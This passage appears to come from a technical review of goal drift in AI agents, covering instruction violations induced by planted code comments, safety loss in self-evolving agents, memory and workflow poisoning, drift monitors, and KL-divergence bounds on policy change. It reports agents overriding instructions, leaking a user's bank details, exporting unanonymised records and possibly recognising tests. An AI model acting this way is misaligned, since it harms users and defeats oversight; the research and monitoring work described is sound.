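The violations depended strongly on which value the instruction opposed. When GPT-5 mini had instructions to favour usefulness over privacy, it never broke them without the comments and almost always broke them with the comments. When its instructions favoured efficiency over security, its violation rate under pressure rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. In the opposite direction, with instructions to protect privacy or security and comments against them, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 showed little drift. (With at most ten runs per condition, an observed rate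 of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 70%.)

By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 violated its instructions most clearly when they were to protect privacy and the comments contained arguments for usefulness. It even sent the user a message saying that it was exporting the records without anonymisation.

Some of the violations were probably mistakes. In one pair of experiments, agents were instructed to write certain passwords into the code, and the script counted a violation whenever none of them appeared. It counted more and more violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1, even without hostile comments. But a language model that checked the transcripts for deliberate violations did not confirm them, and the researchers suspect that the agents had simply failed to follow the instruction.

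The asymmetry suggests that training gave these models values of their own, and that they reverted to those values when they found a reason in the code. An agent that refuses to put passwords in source code may have drifted from its instructions towards what its developer intended. The agents may instead have treated an official-looking notice as a newer instruction. Either way, the danger is that anyone who can edit the code can steer the agent by inventing a security concern. The study covered only small codebases, forced either-or choices and three pairs of values that all concern safety. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift, targets longer coding sessions.

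### Drift that outlasts the task

In all of these experiments, starting a new conversation would have removed the drift. Shao and colleagues studied agents whose changes persist, and tested changes to the weights, memory, tools and workflow separately.

To measure drift caused by changes to a model's weights, researchers compared published models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested this way became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training on two models with 7 billion parameters and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A computer-use agent trained by another method stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

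One of the Absolute-Zero models gave safe responses to 59.5% of harmful requests after self-training. A further round of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. If both figures refer to the 400 requests in HarmBench, one of the study's benchmarks, the gain is 13 requests, which could be due to chance.

Memory and workflow produced larger changes. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and writing down strategies. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code. In a separate test, they gave seven models hand-written records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which an action had earned good feedback. They then gave the models a new case in which the same action would do harm. They also used an automatic search to redesign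 a system's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its coding. The mitigations in the last column are short additions to the prompt, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of coding strategies | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
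| Memory of past cases | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Reporting only the refusal rate would exaggerate the harm. The coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, because a quarter of its responses after the change were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The researchers designed the records to mislead, so the 71.8% does not estimate how often drift occurs in actual use. In one medical case, an agent that had earned good feedback for reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

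The redesigned workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and selected one. The selection step tended to prefer more detailed solutions, which could be more dangerous when the request was malicious. The model's weights had not changed, and presumably neither had its goal, if it had one.

The results for tools are harder to interpret as drift because there is no earlier baseline to compare them with. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents had to vet outside code containing hidden malware, the best model refused only 7.28% of it. Explicitly asking that model to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69.0%. These agents were careless from the start, but when an agent keeps its tools, one careless decision can cause a lasting change.

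### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABENCH* that Shao and colleagues showed an overall decline in safety without tying particular failures to the agent's evolution. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% on 160 requests, which chance alone cannot explain, but the cause might be something other than the lessons in the agent's memory. For example, any long block of text in the context could weaken refusals. A control agent with an equally long but irrelevant memory would test that.

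SEABench pairs each evolving agent with a copy that never updates itself. The agents act as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, financial records and health records. Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences has five tasks that the evolving agent can learn from, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent can rewrite only one part of itself, either its standing instructions, its memory or its tools.

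In one sequence, an agent running on Grok 4.3 learned from insurance paperwork to include full membership numbers in all administrative output, and recorded this as a permanent rule. Later, the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner and to give him the full picture, including her bank details. The evolved agent sent him her account number and insurance identifiers, while an unchanged copy of the agent withheld them.

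Across three models, the evolved agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%). The twins failed none, because an automatic search had rewritten the tests to find versions that the evolved agent failed and its twin passed. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting cases may not be representative.

The full set of candidate tests from the search gives a better estimate of the difference. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). Both agents failed on 591 candidates, so more than half of the evolved agents' failures would probably have happened without any evolution. Only the evolved agent failed on another 514, and only the twin failed on 242, which leaves a net 272 extra failures, or about 8 percentage points. Even this figure comes from a search that favoured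 failures by the evolved agent, so the effect on ordinary tasks could be smaller.

The researchers also point out a limit of the pairing. The twin lacks everything the agent wrote during its evolution, so the comparison cannot show which rule or tool caused a failure. That would require a copy that differs from the evolved agent in a single item. Making one is feasible here because the changes, unlike changes to weights, are in readable files that an engineer can delete one at a time.

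The agents' written reasoning changed too. In traces from Kimi K2.5, the evolved agent kept unsupported claims in 69.6% of cases, compared with 43.3% for its twin. It recognised a safety boundary and then overrode it in 39.2% of cases, compared with 20.8% for the twin. A monitor trained on these patterns caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked much less well for changes to tools, where the reasoning can look harmless even though the tool's code is faulty.

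SEABench tested the most recent models of any of these experiments. On the selected tests, the failure rate was 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna, 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 60.8% for Kimi K2.5. None of the studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026, and the evidence on self-training, hand-written memories and drift under direct pressure is limited to models from 2025 or earlier. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that newer models showed almost none of the drift that Arike and colleagues had measured under pressure, so the older figures may not apply to current models. But many of the same newer models drifted again when the set-up changed, so the problem may not have gone away.

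### An index built from similarity

A company that wants to monitor drift routinely would prefer a single number to a new simulation each time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose one, the Goal Drift Index, which compares an agent's current answer to a task with its original answer. It has four components:

- Semantic drift, with a weight of 0.38, compares the meanings of the two answers. A language model turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is half of one minus the cosine similarity between them.
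- Distributional drift (0.29) measures how far the embeddings of recent answers have moved as a group from those of the original answers.
- Structural drift (0.21) compares features such as length, number of lines and the presence of code blocks.
- Lexical drift (0.12) compares how often each word or part of a word occurs.

The index is the weighted sum, and a value above 0.44 counts as excessive drift. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold to match human judgements of drift on 54 observations from 18 tasks, which is a small sample for fitting that many quantities. They then had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, revise its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. The average index was 0.335, and it levelled off after three to five cycles. The divergence in Dongre and colleagues' conversations also settled near a fixed level.

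All four components measure differences between texts, and a text can change a great deal while the goal behind it stays the same. Suppose the refund agent rewrites a refusal letter as a bulleted list. With invented component values of 0.10 for meaning, 0.55 for distribution, 0.90 for structure and 0.50 for vocabulary, the index would be 0.45, which is high enough to raise an alarm. Now suppose the agent changes only "cannot" to "will", so that the refusal becomes an approval. Invented values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03 for the same components would give an index of about 0.03. The formula gives no extra weight to the word that changes the decision.

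The index also counts improvement as drift, because correcting a wrong first answer to a mathematics problem means changing it. The experiment measures in-context drift, since each cycle only gives the model a new prompt based on feedback about its last answer and never changes its weights.

The average index in every domain was below the limit of 0.44, but if the values follow a bell curve, roughly a fifth of the tasks were over it. The index had a standard deviation of 0.12 across tasks, so the limit is less than one standard deviation above the mean. The study had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it cannot show that they reduced drift.

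The paper reports convergence inconsistently. It counts a task as converged when the quality of its answers changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, both times as 173 of 189. That count works out to 91.5%, but a figure caption states that 72.5% of tasks did not converge within 20 cycles, which matches 27.5%. The paper also counts 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 for each task, although tasks were supposed to stop when they converged, on average after eight or nine cycles. A claim about long-term stability depends on how long the tasks ran, and readers cannot tell this for most of them.

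### Telling a shift from noise

A threshold is useful only if its users know how often an unchanged agent would cross it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time.

A fixed probe set keeps the shop from mistaking harder claims for a change in the agent. This is a collection of test cases that stays the same from one version to the next and never enters the training data. (It has nothing to do with the linear probes that read a network's activations.)

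With a fixed set, the shop can also compare versions case by case. Cases that both agents pass or both fail don't show which is worse. In the SEABench candidates, that leaves 756 cases where only one agent failed. If evolution made no difference, each agent should account for about 378 of those failures, with a standard deviation of about 14. The actual split was 514 to 242, almost ten standard deviations from even. If the candidates were independent, the probability of such a split would be about 2 in 10²³, but many are revisions of one another, so that figure overstates the evidence.

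Repeated samples average out the agent's randomness, but a test set still needs a variety of cases. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 5% of ineligible claims on average, and its approval probability varies between claims with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One answer on each of 1,000 claims estimates the average with a standard error of 0.7 points. With a hundred answers on each of ten claims, the total is the same but the standard error is 3.2 points, because the estimate depends heavily on which ten claims are in the set.

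The learning process also needs to be repeated. Das and colleagues note that the same task can lead an agent to write a harmful rule in one run, a different rule in another and nothing in a third. A thousand tests of one evolved agent measure that agent precisely but provide little information about how often the process produces agents like it. To find out, the shop would have to retrain several copies from the same starting point and test them all.

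Repeating the test every week also makes false alarms more likely. If an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of failing each week's test, and the weeks are independent, it has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. The shop could keep that yearly chance below 5% with a stricter weekly threshold of about 0.1%, but it would have to fix the number of tests in advance.

A sequential test allows the shop to check its results as often as it likes. In the simplest version, the shop draws ineligible claims at random from its probe set and keeps a running score that starts at 1. It wants to detect a rise in wrongful approvals from 1% to 5%. An approval is five times as likely at the higher rate, so each approval multiplies the score by 5. A refusal is slightly less likely, so each refusal multiplies the score by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

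If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at a score of 20 then has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever going off falsely, however long the shop continues.

If the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.041 per claim on average. This growth rate is the KL divergence between the current and launch policies, which here determines how quickly the shop can detect the change. The alarm sounds after an average of 73 to 112 claims.

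This version detects drift slowly if the agent behaves well for a long time first. After 1,000 claims at the launch rate, the score is typically around e⁻²⁵, and a rise to 5% would then take nearly 700 more claims to detect. The usual remedy, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes a false alarm certain eventually, so the guarantee is instead that the average number of claims before a false alarm is at least as large as the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, the shop would wait at least 10,000 claims on average for a false alarm, and would detect a rise to 5% within an average of 262 claims.

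Both guarantees assume that the shop knows the launch rate. If the launch version approved 1.5% of ineligible claims but the shop had measured 1% by chance, the alarm could sound more often than guaranteed without any drift. Setting the test's lower rate at 2% would leave some room for error, but the test would detect drift more slowly. The judge also has to stay fixed, because when a language model grades the answers, an upgrade to that model can look like a change in the agent.

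Drift that appears only in situations missing from the probe set will go undetected at any threshold. The SEABench assistant learned its rule from insurance forms and then disclosed confidential information in a message about dinner. Someone writing test cases at launch might not have thought to include that combination. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Inherited Goal Drift* reports signs of such recognition in some of its transcripts.

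## If every update is small, how far can the agent move?

Tests on a fixed probe set detect drift only after it has happened. To prevent it, the shop could limit how much each update changes the policy. Suppose it rejects any weekly update whose KL divergence from the previous week's version exceeds 0.001 on ineligible claims. A rise in wrongful approvals from 1% to 5% has a KL divergence of 0.041, so each permitted change is small by comparison.

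### Adding up small steps

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a total variation distance of at most √(0.001/2) ≈ 0.022 per update. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the launch version to the current one is at most the sum of the weekly distances. With a KL limit of κ per update, the bound after K updates is

TV(current, launch) ≤ K√(κ/2).

The bound is 0.22 after ten updates, but after 45 it exceeds 1 and gives no information. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, prove this bound for one fixed history at a time. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the same two steps to derive what it calls a policy drift bound.

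The agent in this case can end up approving almost all ineligible claims, although in general a bound can stop being informative when an agent has barely moved. If every update uses the full 0.001 to make approvals more likely, the agent approves 10% of ineligible claims after 10 updates, 27% after 20, 48% after 30, 88% after 50 and more than 99% after 62. The bound allows a rise that large after 44 updates, so it is only moderately loose.

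The KL divergences of those 62 updates add up to 0.062, but the final version's divergence from the launch version is 4.5. KL divergence adds up over the decisions within a task but not over successive updates, so a log of small weekly values gives little information about the total change.

Tightening the weekly limit slows drift less than proportionally. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in probability, so under a limit 100 times stricter, the agent needs only ten times as many updates to move the same distance, about 610. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) finds a similar relation for an agent whose partner keeps learning. A behaviour is guaranteed to stay reliable for a number of updates inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate, after which it may or may not fail.

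The 62-update route requires every update to push in the same direction. If the direction were random, the steps would partly cancel, and after 62 updates the agent would typically be only about eight steps from where it started. But training on customer ratings may favour refunds every week. (An update rule that pulls the agent back towards a fixed point can also limit drift.)

Another option is to shrink each successive update. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (2026) analyses a method in which the total variation allowed at update k is proportional to 1/k^1.5. Even over infinitely many updates, the total is at most 2.612 times the first limit, or 0.058 if the first is 0.022. But the agent almost stops learning, since the 52nd update could change the approval rate by at most 0.006 percentage points. The same paper shows that PPO, a popular training method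 that clips the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one update, has no comparable limit on total drift over the updates where the clip is inactive. It doesn't claim that PPO drifts without limit in practice.

### Measuring from the launch version

The shop could instead compare every new version with a frozen copy of the launch version and reject any whose KL divergence from it exceeds 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation from launch then stays below 0.16, however many updates follow. For an agent that starts with a 1% approval rate, an exact calculation gives a maximum of 5.5%. An agent moving as fast as the weekly limit of 0.001 allows would reach that maximum during its seventh update.

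This limit would still have permitted the rise from 1% to 5%. It also restricts useful learning, because an agent that needs to change more than the limit allows has to stop improving or get a new reference point. If the shop re-approves the agent every quarter and measures the next quarter's 0.05 limit from the newly approved version, small changes can add up again. The agent could go from 1% to over 99% in nine quarters without breaking the rule.

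### From policy change to lost value

Small differences per decision can become large over a task. The launch and current versions differ by 0.04 in total variation on one ineligible claim. Over 20 such claims, the launch version has an 18% chance of making at least one wrongful approval and the current version has a 64% chance, a difference of 0.46. Adding up the total variation for each claim bounds this difference at 0.8. Adding up the KL divergence and applying Pinsker's inequality once, at the end, gives a bound of 0.64. KL divergence is the better quantity to add over a long task because its bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions rather than in proportion to it.

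To turn a change in policy into a loss of reward, researchers use the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It uses the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a is in state s than the old policy's average choice there, if the old policy makes all later decisions. Writing J for expected discounted reward, the lemma states that

J(new) − J(old) = (average advantage of the new policy's actions)/(1 − γ),

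where the average is over the states that the new policy visits, with earlier states counting for more. Both policies must face the same environment and the same reward function.

Suppose every step is an ineligible claim, a wrongful approval has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99. Under the launch policy, each claim has an expected reward of −0.01, so approving has an advantage of −0.99 and refusing has an advantage of 0.01. The current policy's average advantage is 0.05 × (−0.99) + 0.95 × 0.01 = −0.04. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives a loss of 4. Calculating the expected discounted return directly gives the same loss, since it falls from −1 to −5.

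The lemma is exact, but it requires knowing which states the new policy will visit, and engineers have data only from the old policy before release. *CRL-VLA* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn one task after another. It splits the change in an old task's value into two parts. The first comes from the new policy acting differently in the states that the old policy visited, and the second comes from those actions leading it to different states.

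Their proof then drops the first part. As a result, their printed bound, 2γMD/(1 − γ)², allows no loss at all when γ = 0, although a single bad decision can obviously cost something. Here M is the largest advantage in absolute value, and D is the square root of twice the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. Keeping both parts gives

|J(new) − J(old)| ≤ MD/(1 − γ)².

The printed bound is at least this large when γ is 0.5 or more, so it still holds for the discount factors engineers normally use.

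With the numbers from the refund example, the corrected bound is about 2,800, although approving every claim would lose only 100 in total and the true loss is 4. The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) allows for one changed decision that could lead to worse situations for the rest of the run, which cannot happen if the claims are unrelated. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the average KL divergence would have to be below about 5 billionths. In the formula, policy changes matter less where the choice of action makes little difference, because M is then small. Zeng and colleagues use this to justify controlling M on old tasks as well as the divergence.

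Trust-region methods apply the same reasoning to individual updates. Schulman and colleagues introduced the best-known one, TRPO, in 2015. *ANO* (2026) restates its main theorem, which guarantees a minimum value for the new policy. This minimum is an estimate made with the old policy's data, minus β times the square of the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state, where β is a constant that grows with the length of the task. Because the penalty is squared, a small enough step in a promising direction is guaranteed to improve the policy.

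But this improvement is in the training reward, measured from the previous version. If the shop trains on customer ratings, each of the 62 updates on the way to 99% could be guaranteed to improve ratings.

For language models, which usually learn without discounting, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar bound in which the number of tokens, T, takes the place of 1/(1 − γ). In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate such bounds for a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token and a largest possible reward of 1. The classical bound on the error in the predicted improvement is 1,677. Their own best bound is 8.2, or 4.1 with additional measurements of total variation, which is still too large to give a guarantee. If only the per-token maximum is known,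 it must be below about 0.000003 for their bounds to fall under 1.

A simpler calculation is more useful for limiting drift. If the KL divergence over the whole response is 0.01, as Li and colleagues assume in the same example, the expected reward of the two versions can differ by at most √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.07. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a model's average score, measured from its fixed initial policy. The bound limits how much a model can lose on a reward with a known range, but it cannot show that an update is an improvement. How well such limits work in training has to be tested by experiment.

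### What a small average can hide

A limit on the average KL divergence over all ineligible claims can still let the agent reverse its behaviour on a few of them. Suppose one ineligible claim in a hundred is for jewellery. The agent goes from approving 1% of these jewellery claims to approving 99%, and treats all other claims as before. The divergence on the jewellery claims is about 4.5, so the average is 4.5/100 = 0.045, which is within the shop's limit of 0.05.

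Li and colleagues prove that no formula can turn a limit on the average divergence between two policies into a limit on the worst case. If the policies have a divergence of 1 in a context that occurs with probability p and agree everywhere else, the average is p, which can be arbitrarily small while the maximum stays at 1. Capping the divergence on every tested claim would leave the untested ones uncovered, a limitation that Zou and Donz also note for their cumulative bound.

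Rare actions are a similar problem. If the launch version would take some disastrous action with probability one in a million, a KL limit of 0.05 allows that probability to rise to about 0.6%, which is still low but 6,400 times the original. The limit completely rules out an action only if the launch version gave it probability zero.

### When the anchor is an imitation

Developers often use KL divergence to keep a language model close to a base model that learned to predict human text, hoping this will prevent the model from doing things people wouldn't do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it may not, because an imitator assigns some probability to behaviour that the people it imitates would avoid.

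Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose human clerks never pay claims without a receipt, but a model trained on their decisions gives such payments a probability of 0.1% because past decisions don't rule them out. The divergence of the clerks from the model is only 0.001. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the clerks.

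Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the clerks will behave as they always have until some new event happens, such as the first claim from Iceland, and will then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. No past data can count against this hypothesis, because the event has never happened. If the extra instructions take 20 bits of code, the imitator gives such hypotheses at least about one millionth of its total weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward indefinitely, while adding at most 14 nats in total to its KL divergence from the imitator.

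More training data barely helps. Events that have already happened can no longer be triggers, but simple new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a text conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Its KL divergence from the base model was capped at 10 or 20 for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little because the base model expected the pattern to continue. With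 a cap of 10, the agent learned to stay silent only partly.

A KL divergence of 10 from the base model corresponds roughly to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after a student's friendly remark. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's transcripts above those of the agent with a KL budget of 20 in 89% of comparisons.

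The theorem makes strong assumptions, including the use of Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. The argument matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is harmful and the agent is capable enough to find a way to get it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether policies that nearly maximise reward are generally simple. The experiment's KL limits were also 200 to 400 times the shop's limit of 0.05. If the shop's limit covered everything the agent ever does, it would allow a switch that requires a KL divergence of 14 only about 0.6% of the time. But if it applies to the average per claim, the total allowed reaches 14 after about 280 claims. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence.

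Limiting total variation instead would be worse. With a limit of 0.16, the agent could take an action 16% of the time that the clerks never take, even if the anchor copied the clerks perfectly.

They propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the clerks and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in the set, an agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the clerks. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator, and it might ask for help often at first.

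### When the reward has extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a different objection, which applies even if the anchor is perfect. The paper writes the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. The effect of a KL limit then depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

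Suppose the error under the launch policy has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. An agent could make errors above 10,000 occur once in 1,000 cases, which would add at least 10 to its average reward with a KL divergence from the launch policy of about 0.02. If it instead made errors above one million occur once in 100,000 cases, the gain would still be at least 10, but the divergence would fall to about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

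If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, an agent can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the launch policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the divergence is so small. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The proof for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text.

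The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence. They also examined two open-source reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers, and found mostly light tails, though the result for one model on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best result 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 and the average reward by only about 0.02.

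If the errors and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty increases true utility without limit. But independence is doubtful. Gao and colleagues found in earlier experiments that optimising a reward model too far made true performance worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because high-error answers also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

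A reward with a maximum prevents catastrophic Goodhart, so customer ratings from one to five stars are safe from it. But the same mathematics applies to real losses if they are heavy-tailed. A refund agent can lose at most the price of the item on each claim, so a small KL divergence over all its decisions limits its expected loss. A share-trading agent may have no maximum loss, so a policy very close to the original could have an enormous expected loss. Capping the trading agent's reward would not solve this, because the agent would then have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

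## When does a sequence of updates settle down?

Small updates can add up to a large change in an agent's behavior when nothing corrects it. Suppose the shop adds a correction by keeping a file of decisions from its human clerks, who approved 1% of ineligible claims. Each week it trains the agent on one clerk decision for every nine of the agent's own, and the new version copies the approval rate of this mixture. If the agent now approves 5%, the next version approves 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%. The gap between the agent and the clerks has fallen from 4 percentage points to 3.6.

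The clerks' rate of 1% is a fixed point of this process, a policy that the update leaves unchanged. The update is also a contraction, which means it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Agents at 5% and 21% move to 4.6% and 19%, so the gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 14.4. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a space with no missing points has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any start.

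A Lyapunov function is a more general tool for proving that a process settles. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else and lower after every update. For the refund agent, the distance from 1% is a Lyapunov function.

### Correction against disturbance

Real updates also add errors, for example from an unusual week of claims. Let λ be the fraction of the existing deviation that an update keeps, and ε the most that it adds. If d is the deviation after some number of updates, the next deviation is at most λd + ε. Starting from d₀, after t updates the deviation is at most

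λᵗd₀ + ε(1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ).

When λ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches ε/(1 − λ), so an agent that starts at the fixed point never moves farther than that from it. Here are the numbers for ε = 0.02, which is close to the largest weekly change in total variation that the shop's KL limit of 0.001 allowed.

| λ | Updates until half of a single error is gone | Largest deviation after 52 updates | Limit |
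|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 1 | never | 1.04 | none |

Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the limit of 2 for λ = 0.99 gives no information. With λ = 1 the bound grows by ε at every update, as it did without correction.

The quantity 1 − λ measures the strength of the correction, and the limit is the disturbance divided by that strength. The same ratio appears in control engineering when a camera follows a moving target. If a runner moves 2 degrees a second and the camera closes a tenth of the gap each second, the camera ends up trailing by 20 degrees. Goal drift in a population of agents can work the same way. If agents that earn high ratings are copied more often, selection pulls the population's average objective towards high ratings while retraining pulls it back. The average then settles at a distance equal to the pull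 of selection divided by the strength of correction.

Halving the disturbance lowers the limit as much as doubling the correction, so the choice between no longer rewarding the wrong behaviour and correcting it afterwards depends on how much effort each takes. But removing the disturbance entirely brings the limit to zero, while even complete correction, with λ = 0, leaves each update's own error of ε. The formula describes only the average, so a small group of agents could keep drifting while the population as a whole looks stable.

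### Learners that shape their own data

So far the disturbance has come from outside, but a deployed agent also changes the data it will learn from. Fraudsters adapt to the refund agent, and some customers stop filing claims that it always refuses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this feedback for predictive models. In one of its examples, a bank estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

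D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ), which are deployed next. A fixed point of this process is called a "performatively stable" model. It already has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.

Whether retraining gets there depends on three constants:

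- The sensitivity s is the furthest that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. (The researchers measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.)
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- The curvature m is the least amount by which the loss bends upwards as the parameters change.

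Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/m. If s is less than m/β, this factor is below 1 and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. In their simplest example, a model predicts a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With suitable numbers, retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25, the limit given by the earlier formula ε/(1 − λ).

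Dropping any one of the conditions can prevent convergence. For example, if every outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is lower, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Something similar could happen to the shop if fraudsters moved to electronics whenever the agent became stricter about clothing, and moved back when it became stricter about electronics.

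Updates can also move away from a fixed point. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example in which, with β and m both equal to 1, retraining replaces θ with 1 + sθ. For s = 0.5, the process converges to 2. For s = 1.5, the fixed point is −2, but an agent that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 2.5, then 4.75. Smaller steps only slow this movement away, because a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 + 0.5η. Limiting the size of each weekly update also only slows it, because the limit doesn't change the direction in which the feedback pushes.

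With finite data, retraining can at best get close to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for this case requires s to be below m/(2β). The number of samples it requires per round grows exponentially with the number of features in the data, so it is of little practical use for a language model. If the product of s and the desired accuracy is 0.1, ten features require about 10 billion samples per round, up to constant factors.

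Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the condition on how people respond. This matters because real responses can be abrupt. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can greatly change the outcome. They consider a learner that updates after every round and keeps all its past versions. If its average regret tends to zero, then the mixture that picks one of those versions at random is stable, meaning that no single model would do better on the data the mixture produces. In the alternating example above, retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest round gives models that approach ½. After 52 rounds, the general bound guarantees that no single model would beat the mixture's average squared error by more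 than about 0.10.

This kind of stability is too weak to limit drift, because the theorem applies only to the mixture and the individual versions may keep changing. The shop would also have to keep old versions in service and send each claim to one of them at random.

### Models retrained on their own outputs

A generative model can shape its own training data more directly, by producing it. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, start with the simplest case, where one fits a bell curve to some data, draws n samples from it, fits a new curve to those samples and repeats. The expected spread shrinks towards zero because each round loses a little variety and nothing restores it. Increasing n slows the collapse but doesn't stop it.

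Keeping the original data in the training set can stop it. Let r be the number of generated samples for each real one. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a model that starts close enough to the best available one converges back to it if

r(1 + Lw/α) < ½,

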